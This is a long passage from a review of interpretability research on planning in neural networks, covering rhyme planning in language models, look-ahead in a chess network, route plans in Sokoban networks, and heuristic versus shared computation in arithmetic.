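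Without steering the model, Maar and colleagues examined a feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". They found it with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network similar to a transcoder. In couplets with that rhyme, the feature is also active on the newline after the first line, but not on the newline after the second, where the model has no rhyme left to make. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a model that does not respond to steering at the newline, does not show this pattern. Gemma2 9B therefore appears to represent the rhyme at the newline when the next line needs it.

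### Whether earlier words prepare for the rhyme

Maar and colleagues used their regeneration test to find out whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it. After a first line ending in "brick", a model might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The test removes the first line and the final word, and the model has to complete "And stood for years, enduring every". If it still supplies a word ending in "-ick" more often than chance, the remaining words must favour that rhyme. To estimate chance, the researchers measured how often the regenerated word fell into other rhyme families.

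All 23 models scored above chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. This is evidence that the models prepare for the rhyme before the final word. A changed final word alone would not show this, because a model that ignored the rhyme until then could change that word and leave the rest of the line unsuited to it. In Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, the scores were similar whether the researchers steered the last word or the newline.

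In this test, a line's subject can favour a rhyme without any planning, because a first line about rain invites a second line about weather, where "rain" is a likely word. Steering helps control for this, since the rest of the first line stays the same, but averages over lines that end in words like "rain" and "pain" may carry some of those words' meaning along with their sound. The test also does not show how early the preparation begins. One steered line in Gemma2 9B reads "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain", where "sun and" is enough to make "rain" likely. In the "golden light" example, the steered line departs from the original after two words, which suggests earlier influence, but the researchers chose that couplet for analysis. In their comparison of models that rhyme reliably, an earlier departure did not necessarily go with better rhyming, and sometimes the rhyming word arrived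 before the line would naturally end.

In Hanna and Ameisen's test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the model can still see the first line. They took two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under steering towards a new rhyme, and removed the last word of each. The model then supplied a last word while they continued to steer it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the steered line than after the normal one, but it was about equally likely to do so after either. With the steering off, the model ended the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time and the normal line with it almost 100 per cent of the time. The second figure is inflated because the researchers had selected couplets that the model already rhymed correctly. They conclude that the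 models lack strong backward planning.

Steering did change the words in between. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines diverged from the original line sooner than lines sampled at random from the same model. But by this measure, the new words fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

The two tests can give different results for the same behaviour. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering supplies the target sound when the model fills in the last word. A good rhymer can finish many half-written lines with a suitable word, so preparation can add little. In the regeneration test, the model gets information about the sound only from the line, so even slight preparation should raise the score. If models adjust their lines slightly towards the rhyme, the regeneration test could therefore give a positive result and Hanna and Ameisen's test a null one. Hanna and Ameisen's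 steering was also weaker, and their rule for identifying rhyme features missed a fair number of them, so some of the original rhyme may have remained. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither study applied both tests to the same lines.

Hanna and Ameisen did find some preparation over short distances. In a small minority of couplets, Qwen-3 14B had a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". They also amplified such features while models continued sentences from simple children's stories. The models often produced the word, and sometimes adapted the wording before it to fit, as in "had a recurring dream". But even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10 per cent of outputs did both and stayed coherent. These experiments are a further reason for caution about the injections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because models can write towards an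 amplified word even in ordinary prose, where they were probably not planning for one.

### How much of the conflict remains

| Study | Models | Where researchers intervened | How they tested the words before the rhyme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | Graph for "like", and new lines after suppression or injection | Specific words at the newline that shape the line, in about half of poems |
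| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Last word and newline | Regeneration without the first line | Last word works in all models, newline clearly in two; all regenerate above chance |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | End of the first line | Completion with the first line in view and steering on | New rhyme about 40 per cent of the time in the larger models; no strong backward planning |
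| Ma and Rui | Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion | Last word and newline | None | Last word works in most models, newline in one |

Nearly all of the apparent conflict between Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui comes from their emphasis on different intervention sites. Both find that interventions at the last word work in almost any model that rhymes. At the newline, both find an effect in Gemma 3 at 27 billion parameters and no sizable effect in Qwen-3 or Llama-3. Ma and Rui conclude that only one model has a causally active planning site, but this holds only for the newline. Taken literally, their definition of such a site would include the last word in most of their models, because replacing the activations there redirects the rhyme.

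They also did not test backward planning, because they counted only the final rhyme and their prompts already contained the first words of the second line. Even the handoff in Gemma-3-27B therefore shows only that the newline influences how the model ends the line. The regeneration scores of Maar and colleagues provide the evidence that it also influences the earlier words.

Much of the disagreement between Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen comes from what they measure, and their definitions of planning widen it. Maar and colleagues count a model as planning if it aims for a rhyme family without choosing a particular word. A model that looks up the sound halfway through a line and then adjusts a phrase or two could count as planning by their standard but barely qualify by Hanna and Ameisen's.

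"Universal" is therefore a fair description of a modest ability. In models with 1 billion parameters or more, the required rhyme influences some of the words before it, though only weakly in the smallest models. The evidence does not show that these models choose the rhyming word before starting the line. The strongest evidence for such a choice comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a representation of one word was present at the newline and removing it changed the middle of the line. Gemma3 27B may do something similar, but most of the evidence for it concerns sounds rather than words.

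None of these differences in method explains why some models use the newline and others don't. Size alone can't be the reason, because Gemma2 9B uses it and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, isn't necessary, since the base versions of the two Gemma models also respond to steering at the newline. Tokenization alone doesn't explain the difference either. Gemma treats the comma and the line break at the end of a line as separate tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama combine them into one, but Gemma-3-1B, 4B and 12B split text the same way as Gemma-3-27B and show no effect at the newline. Ma and Rui leave open what in the architecture or training of Gemma-3-27B accounts for the difference.

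## Look-ahead in networks trained on games and puzzles

Games remove much of the guesswork in looking for planning. A chess puzzle with a single winning line comes with the best move, the opponent's best reply and the follow-up, so researchers know which future moves to look for before they examine the network. In a couplet, many words could end the second line, so they have to guess which one the model might have planned.

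A chess player can plan a move by looking ahead to what will follow from it, or choose one without planning by recognising a pattern on the current board. For example, the player might see a chance for a fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, and play it because forks usually work. A network might do either, and strong play alone doesn't show which.

### One chess position, step by step

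Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search program. They used only the policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move. This network has 109 million parameters and, without the search program, plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It makes one forward pass per position, so any look-ahead has to happen within its 15 layers.

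Leela is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Any square can attend to any other. The network scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that it would store future moves at the squares they involve.

In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move loses a piece, so it is only worth playing because of the rook move that follows. If Leela looks ahead, its activations at h4 should therefore affect whether it plays the knight to g6, even though no piece lands on h4 until later.

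The researchers tested this with activation patching, one square and one layer at a time. The second input was the same position with one detail changed on the square h6. In an early layer, the choice of move depended most on the activations at h6. In the middle layers it depended on those at h4, where the rook will land on a later move, and in the late layers on those at g6, where the knight lands on the current move.

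The researchers chose alterations that a simple heuristic would mostly miss. From many small random changes, they kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected a smaller, weaker version of Leela.

The pattern held across the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect of patching in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the right move. At layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13 per cent. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, averaged 0.55.

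### How information about the follow-up reaches the first move

Attention heads have to carry the information from h4 to g6, and Jenner and colleagues found that head 12 of layer 12 often does this. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights is the one that carries information from the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

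Other heads seem to compute what the follow-up would achieve. Among Leela's 360 heads, the researchers identified 22 whose attention patterns match the way knights move, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, a rook head could detect that a rook on h4 would attack the king. To test this, the researchers took puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the follow-up and blocked the relevant piece's heads from reading the follow-up's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

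The researchers also trained a probe to name the square where the follow-up would land. It copies the form of an attention weight. If h(y) is the activation vector at square y and a is the landing square of the first move, the probe gives each square the score

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(a)) + c,

where U, V and c are learned. The square with the highest score is its prediction. Accuracy peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12, while the same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights.

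These numbers come from hard tactical puzzles and are weak evidence about ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, removed those that the weaker network could solve or that Leela got wrong, and kept about 22,500. This filter favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the two squares differ. The knight sacrifice is therefore typical of the dataset and also the kind of position with the strongest evidence for look-ahead.

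### Longer lines and more than one line

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares it with others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied this question in the same network and also examined moves further ahead. Both studies count each player's turn as a move, so the seventh move is the first player's fourth.

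Cruz found faint information about the seventh move. A probe for its landing square did better than the same probe on a random network, but its accuracy was low. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first move in most groups of puzzles. Head 12 of layer 12, which links the follow-up to the first move, also seems to carry information back from the fifth move.

How Leela looks ahead depends heavily on the kind of position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. When the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the follow-up lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice, head 12 of layer 12 matters most. When all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When all three land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Head 12 of layer 12 also has a larger effect in positions that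 lead to checkmate, while another head in the same layer has a larger effect in positions that do not.

This looks like a set of specialised parts, but Cruz also found some generality. The head responds to a capture on one square followed by a move to another, and seems to do so whether the pattern occurs at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. So the same head works at several distances into the future, but only for some kinds of sequence. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

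To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. The two moves had follow-ups on different squares. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is close to search as defined in the earlier table of evidence, because the network represents two options and disrupting the follow-up to one shifts its choice towards the other. However, Cruz did not identify a component that compares the two lines.

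Such a component may not be necessary. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced how a newer Leela network arrives at each of its candidate moves. They replaced both its attention and its MLPs with sparse features, whereas the 2025 attribution graphs of Claude replaced only the MLPs. The computations for different candidates ran largely in parallel. Since Leela scores each move separately, the candidates may be compared only at the end, when the network turns all the scores into probabilities, and simply by which score is highest.

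Parallel scoring can go wrong even in easy positions. In one that Lin and colleagues studied, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture on g7 35.8 per cent. Its features correctly represented that White's bishop on d3 supports the queen and that Black's rook on f7 defends the square. The researchers trace the mistake to features that give too much weight to what White's g2 pawn has to defend, which pushes the network towards a more cautious move.

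### When the network computes the winning move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that this kind of caution is systematic. They adapted the logit lens, which applies a network's own output stage to the activations of earlier layers, to see which move Leela would choose after each layer. In one puzzle that Leela solves, the network favours queen moves before the first layer, captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12, all of which lose. The correct move, a knight sacrifice that leads to mate on the next turn, becomes its top choice only in the final output.

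In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the right move appears in a middle or late layer and then disappears. Using the filter of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves. They included a forgotten puzzle only if Leela would play the rest of the winning line correctly when given the first move. The winning line ends in checkmate in about 45 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

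The network also looks ahead in these puzzles, computing the winning line even though it does not play it. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests, the landing square of the follow-up move again had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers, and removing the single attention weight in head 12 of layer 12 again lowered the probability of the right move. Probes decoded the follow-up with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

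The researchers attribute the loss to a learned preference for safe play. In 68.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, Leela replaced the right move with a quiet one, although the right moves were mostly checks and captures. Using the king-safety and threat measures from the conventional chess engine Stockfish, they found that late layers increasingly favour safe moves over aggressive ones. When they steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

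The steering results show that the preference can suppress the right move. They are weaker evidence that steering undoes one specific override, because the network with the same steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles are designed to reward bold moves, so a bolder network should do better on them in general. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

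Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether Leela could have learned to prefer the quiet move from its search program, whose results it was trained to imitate. When they ran the search on the forgotten puzzles, it placed 93.1 per cent of its visits on the right move, so training on those positions would have taught the network to play that move. They conclude that the preference for safety is a sensible habit in ordinary games, which the network also applies to rare positions where the safe move is wrong.

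For the argument about motivations, this means that finding a planner inside a model does not establish what the model will do, because some other tendency may suppress the plan. Likewise, a harmless output does not show that the network failed to compute a harmful one. Sandmann and colleagues point to language-model studies in which correct answers can be read from the middle layers but wrong ones replace them in the late layers, for example after a prompt that contains false examples.

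### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The evidence of look-ahead in chess networks comes from a few squares and attention heads at a time, but researchers have decoded whole plans from networks trained on Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player moves around a small walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push against a wall can make the level impossible to solve.

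*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error from rewards alone, without being given a model that predicts the effect of each move. The network is recurrent, so it keeps an internal state from one step to the next. Before each action, it passes this state through the same three layers three times. The state has the same layout as the board, so the activations at each location describe the corresponding square.

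Bush and colleagues set three requirements for planning. The network has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict two things about each square from the activations at its location alone:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

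The probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes connecting boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive passes, forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In some levels, a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one was blocked. The evidence for how plans form and change is weaker because it comes from examples that the researchers selected.

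The interventions give stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, the success rate was 90 to 99 per cent for the player's route and 56 to 81 per cent for the box's route. Random vectors of similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time, with a large spread between trials.

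Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Changing the predicted direction of a box changed the network's action to match 49 per cent of the time. Because a push in a particular direction often leads straight to a dead end, they also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success with any one of them, which raised the figure to 82 per cent. When they stopped intervening on a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

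### What extra thinking time adds

If the network improves its plan on each pass, then more passes before the first move should give a better plan. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes, the plans their probes read out became steadily more accurate. They also found that the network's ability to benefit from extra time developed together with its representation of plans during training.

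The practical gain is modest. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 per cent, but the share fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Much of the gain comes from avoiding early mistakes. In the levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time, before it had a complete route for the others.

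They also noticed that the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step carries a small penalty. Several results suggest that this gives it time to plan:

- Most circles start within the first five steps of a level, when a mistake is most costly.
- The plan is worse than usual when a circle starts, and it improves about 60 per cent faster during a circle than at other times.
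- When the researchers forced the network to wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.
- When they trained versions that could also wait in place at a lower penalty than moving, waiting replaced much of the circling.

Training had therefore rewarded the network for waiting to act until its plan was ready, although it was never instructed to wait. A language model might do something similar by writing more text before it answers, but experiments on a Sokoban network can't show that it does.

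### How the network builds and revises a route

The probes show that plans exist and matter, but not how the network makes them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the mechanism by examining the network's weights. Each layer's state consists of 32 grids of numbers called channels. In many of them, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will go in one particular direction, such as right. The researchers call these path channels, and a plan is the pattern of high values across them.

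They tested this division by erasing what some channels had stored from the previous step, while letting those channels recompute what they could from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference is not due to the number of channels.

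One of their examples is a box with two equally short routes to its target, down and then right, or right and then down. The network settles on a route as follows:

1. Weights that detect boxes and targets raise the values on the squares next to them. This gives each route a starting point at the box and another at the target.
2. Further weights extend each route one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. They favour going straight over turning.
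3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a route also carry negative values back along it, so a route that runs into an obstacle fades and another can take its place.
4. At the box, the two directions suppress each other, and the slightly stronger one soon eliminates the other.

When the researchers removed the connections between the two competing directions, both routes stayed active. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starting points. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40 by 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 grids. Memorised responses to small boards would be unlikely to work on a grid that large.

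In an earlier study, the same group had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the strict sense. They had looked for a value attached to each plan and found none, and they had seen no sign of the network considering several plans at once. The 2025 work probably explains why they found no values. The strength of the activations along a route serves as its value, so there was no separate number for a probe to find. The 2025 work also shows two routes present at the same time and competing, and the researchers could switch off that competition.

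This is the clearest case of search in any of the networks discussed so far, though the network evaluates routes crudely. Its activations do not encode how long a route is. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

### Finding paths in trees and graphs

Networks trained on puzzles about abstract trees and graphs can be explained even more completely, because they are small and their tasks are simple. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find the path from the root of a binary tree to a given leaf. They found that it works backward from the leaf. Each layer looks up the parent of the node that the previous layer reached, so the number of layers limits how far the network can climb. The network also stores partial paths at other token positions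 and combines them, which extends its reach. Jenner and colleagues cite this result as a sign that Leela might contain something similar, but expect a comparably detailed account of Leela to be much harder to produce.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), by Saparov and colleagues, tests how far this kind of ability scales. They trained small transformers to find a route between two points in a graph, and the networks learned to do it when the training examples were well chosen. For every point in the graph, the network computes the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets into larger ones. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer instead of growing by one step. But as the graphs got larger, the networks had more trouble learning the task, and adding parameters did not solve the problem. This shows that a transformer can have the capacity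 for a search procedure and still fail to learn it, though the result comes from small models trained from scratch on one task and does not set a limit for large language models.

### Othello as a contrasting case

An orderly representation can rest on a patchwork of rules, as it does in a network trained on the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on sequences of legal moves, and probes could read the state of the whole board from its activations, although the training data contained only moves. This result does not establish that the network applies the rules of Othello one move after another, as a person would.

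*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post, reports many neurons that each apply a narrow rule to a small part of the board. Such a rule might mark one square as the opponent's whenever the last move was on a particular square nearby and the squares between them are in a certain state. Together, many of these rules give a board state that is usually right.

The Othello network doesn't need to look ahead, because whether a move is legal depends only on the current board. Its rules therefore don't show that heuristics can replace planning, but they do weaken any inference from a clean probe result to a simple mechanism. A probe could have read a whole plan from the Sokoban network even if the network used a similar collection of rules, though the analysis of its weights makes such a collection unlikely. No one has done an equivalent analysis for Leela, whose heads for different kinds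 of capture and for checkmate suggest at least some specialisation. Researchers have also found collections of heuristics in neural networks that do arithmetic.

### One goal per network

The Sokoban results bear most directly on the idea of a planner with a replaceable goal. Taufeeque and colleagues make the strong claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They note that the network's internal valuation differs slightly from the reward that trained it, because the reward penalizes every step while the path channels do not record length. The difference is harmless here, but it shows that a network can learn an evaluation that differs from its training signal.

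The experiments changed the route the network took but not its aim. A Sokoban network receives the location of the targets as input and plans towards them wherever they are on the board. The aim of putting boxes on targets appears to be part of the weights that start each backward route at a target, and none of the interventions above replaced it with another aim. In chess, steering against caution changed how Leela weighed risks, but Leela still played to win.

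Results from games therefore support the premise that networks can learn planning mechanisms, including ones that nobody designed. They also weaken the argument that a transformer cannot look ahead within one forward pass, since Leela does so in hard tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues say that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. A chess network has one fixed goal, set by the rules, whereas a language model has a different goal in almost every prompt. Studying a chess network therefore can't show whether a planner built for one goal would work for another.

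## Heuristics, and how to tell whether a computation is shared

The Sokoban network builds its routes with something close to a full procedure, while the Othello network works out the board correctly with many small rules. A language model does many kinds of task, so researchers have to ask whether a computation is a heuristic or a full procedure, and also whether the model uses it for one kind of task or many. They have found examples of all four combinations, mostly in arithmetic.

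Whether a model plans with heuristics and whether many tasks share the same planning computation are separate questions, and they affect the argument about motivations differently. A planning heuristic shared by many tasks could serve almost any motive, although it would fail on unusual inputs. Evidence that a model relies on heuristics is therefore not evidence that its planning machinery is specific to a few tasks.

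### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

The standard example of narrow heuristics comes from Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on prompts such as "226 - 68 =" that the models answered correctly. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. To check that these components were sufficient, the researchers replaced the activations of all the others with averages over many arithmetic prompts and calculated

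faithfulness = (C − E) / (M − E),

where C is the model's score for the right answer with only the circuit intact, M is the score of the whole model, and E is the score when they average every component. The result was 0.96 across the four operations, where 1 would mean that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of these MLP layers were enough for correct answers. Many of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is most active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. On "226 - 68 =", several unrelated rules each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the model's answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. For each operation, they matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most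 important neurons to at least one type of pattern.

They tested the account by switching off all the neurons that match one pattern. Accuracy, which had averaged 95 per cent, fell by an average of 29 points on prompts that fit the pattern and by less on other prompts. They could also predict which neurons would matter for a prompt from its numbers alone. Switching those neurons off lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of heuristic neurons for other patterns.

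These heuristics are fairly narrow, since about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, though the rest serve at least one other operation. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the categories of pattern themselves. The models they studied read a number like 226 as a single token, and models that read digits one at a time might add differently. The four models date from 2021 to 2024, so the result is weak evidence about how current models do arithmetic.

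### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

The bag of heuristics reappears in work by Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked seven open models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. If r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of the units, the answer depends on the sign of

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂).

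For this pair the margin is about −0.04, so the second quantity is slightly larger. The models were accurate when the margin was far from zero and made most of their errors near zero, where comparing only the numbers and comparing only the units tend to give different answers.

The researchers then fitted linear formulas to predict how strongly a model preferred one quantity over the other. For Qwen3-4B on metric lengths close to the boundary, the exact margin explained only 2 per cent of the variation in this preference. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76 per cent, while the sizes of those two differences explained 6 per cent. In close cases, therefore, the model's preference depended on which number and which unit were larger, and hardly at all on how much larger they were.

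They also found parts of the activations that correspond to the difference in numbers and the difference in units, and replaced them with values from other prompts. The answer changed as predicted more often than when they did this with the two quantities on a common scale. This is good evidence that the model represents the two differences separately. It is weaker evidence that the model uses crude cues, because the researchers based their predictions on the sum of the two differences, which is the exact margin. A model that added the differences precisely would also pass this test. The evidence for crude cues comes mainly from the pattern of errors.

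Sasaki and colleagues warn that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism the models use. A weighted sum of cues can summarise a model's choices without describing how the model makes them. Their definition of a heuristic is also broad. It covers any rule based on simple cues that gives the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities, even if the rule is nearly always right, so it seems better to treat the difference between heuristics and full procedures as one of degree. A single model may also use both. A reasoning version of Qwen3-4B often converted the units correctly when it wrote out its working.

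### One lookup feature in many settings

Claude 3.5 Haiku has an addition heuristic that it uses far outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the sum. The other finds the last digit, using a lookup feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes sums ending in 5. The lookup feature alone doesn't separate 95 from 45, and the estimate alone doesn't separate 95 from 94, but together they give 95.

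The lookup feature is also active on text that contains no explicit sum. In one astronomical table, where each measurement lasts 38 or 39 minutes, the feature is active when the model predicts that a measurement that began at minute 6 will end at minute 45. It is also active in academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. In the attribution graph for this citation, five features that also appear in plain sums combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

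The researchers tested this by replacing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The sum of 9 and 9 ends in 8, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. So the feature determines the last digit in a citation as it does in an addition problem.

The model can also use the result of a lookup without writing it. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as the next token, as they would in a plain sum. But other features respond to the type of expression, and when they are active, the 4 + 5 features also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate step.

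This is good but narrow evidence of a shared heuristic. It comes mostly from one feature, which the researchers followed into texts where it was already active, and they report the swap for a single citation. They also don't know how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition. The same gap could arise with planning, because a model with a shared planner would still need to recognise when to use it.

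### Full procedures, narrow and shared

Small transformers trained only on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, can learn a full, general procedure for that one task. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training data for a long time and then suddenly starts to do well on new examples. The network usually becomes simpler internally at the same time. Beckmann and Queloz argue that large language models contain such compact mechanisms alongside heuristics, so researchers have to ask which kind handles a particular task.

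*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. Calendar questions had looked like another candidate for a narrow procedure because *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) showed that language models represent weekdays and months as points on a circle. A model could therefore find the day two days after Monday by moving two steps around a circle of seven.

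They showed this by moving activations between tasks at layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs:

- When they moved activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Similar transfers into questions about months, weekdays and hours gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time.
- When they moved activations from a question about months into a sum, the model answered with a number. The number was the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and the model never answered with a month.
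- Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March. When the researchers moved the activations into an addition prompt, these two cases gave different numbers, so the activations held the sum and not just the month.

Some of the model's mistakes also fit this account. When the model wrongly answered a question, such as which month comes twenty months after October, the transferred activations still gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions. In these cases the error came from the step that converts the sum into a month, after the shared addition had worked.

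Much of the computation depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP neurons in layer 18. They include all the neurons that matter for months and weekdays. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. Feucht and colleagues tested a single model on questions that require adding. They did not test subtraction questions such as "what month is four months before July?".

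Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in a close relative of this model. Their account probably differs from that of Feucht and colleagues partly because the two groups describe neurons differently. Each of the 28 neurons responds at regular intervals. One, for example, is active when an even number is added to an odd number, which makes the sum odd. Alone, such a neuron looks like a simple pattern rule. Feucht and colleagues also found that neurons with the same interval together compute the remainder when the sum is divided by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. Combining several remainders narrows down the sum. But Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and the 28 neurons lose accuracy mostly when both numbers are large. Llama may therefore combine something close to a procedure with additional rules.

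### Three tests of sharing

The addition examples rely on different kinds of evidence, and researchers use three main tests to decide whether two tasks share a computation:

- **Overlap.** Researchers identify the parts of the model that matter for each task, then divide the number of parts on both lists by the number on either, which gives overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. The result is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. It needs a baseline, usually the overlap between unrelated tasks.
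- **Transfer.** Researchers take a representation from one task, insert it into another and check whether the output changes as a shared computation would predict.
- **Selective ablation.** Researchers switch off the parts that matter for one task and check whether this harms the tasks that should share them and spares those that should not.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that a high overlap means little without the baseline. In five models, they extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. They built circuits first from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and then from individual MLP neurons. The table gives results from one of their two methods for scoring the importance of each part.

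| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples of the same task (median) | 88.6 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| Overlap between the circuits of different tasks | 0.56 on average | Near zero for most pairs |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

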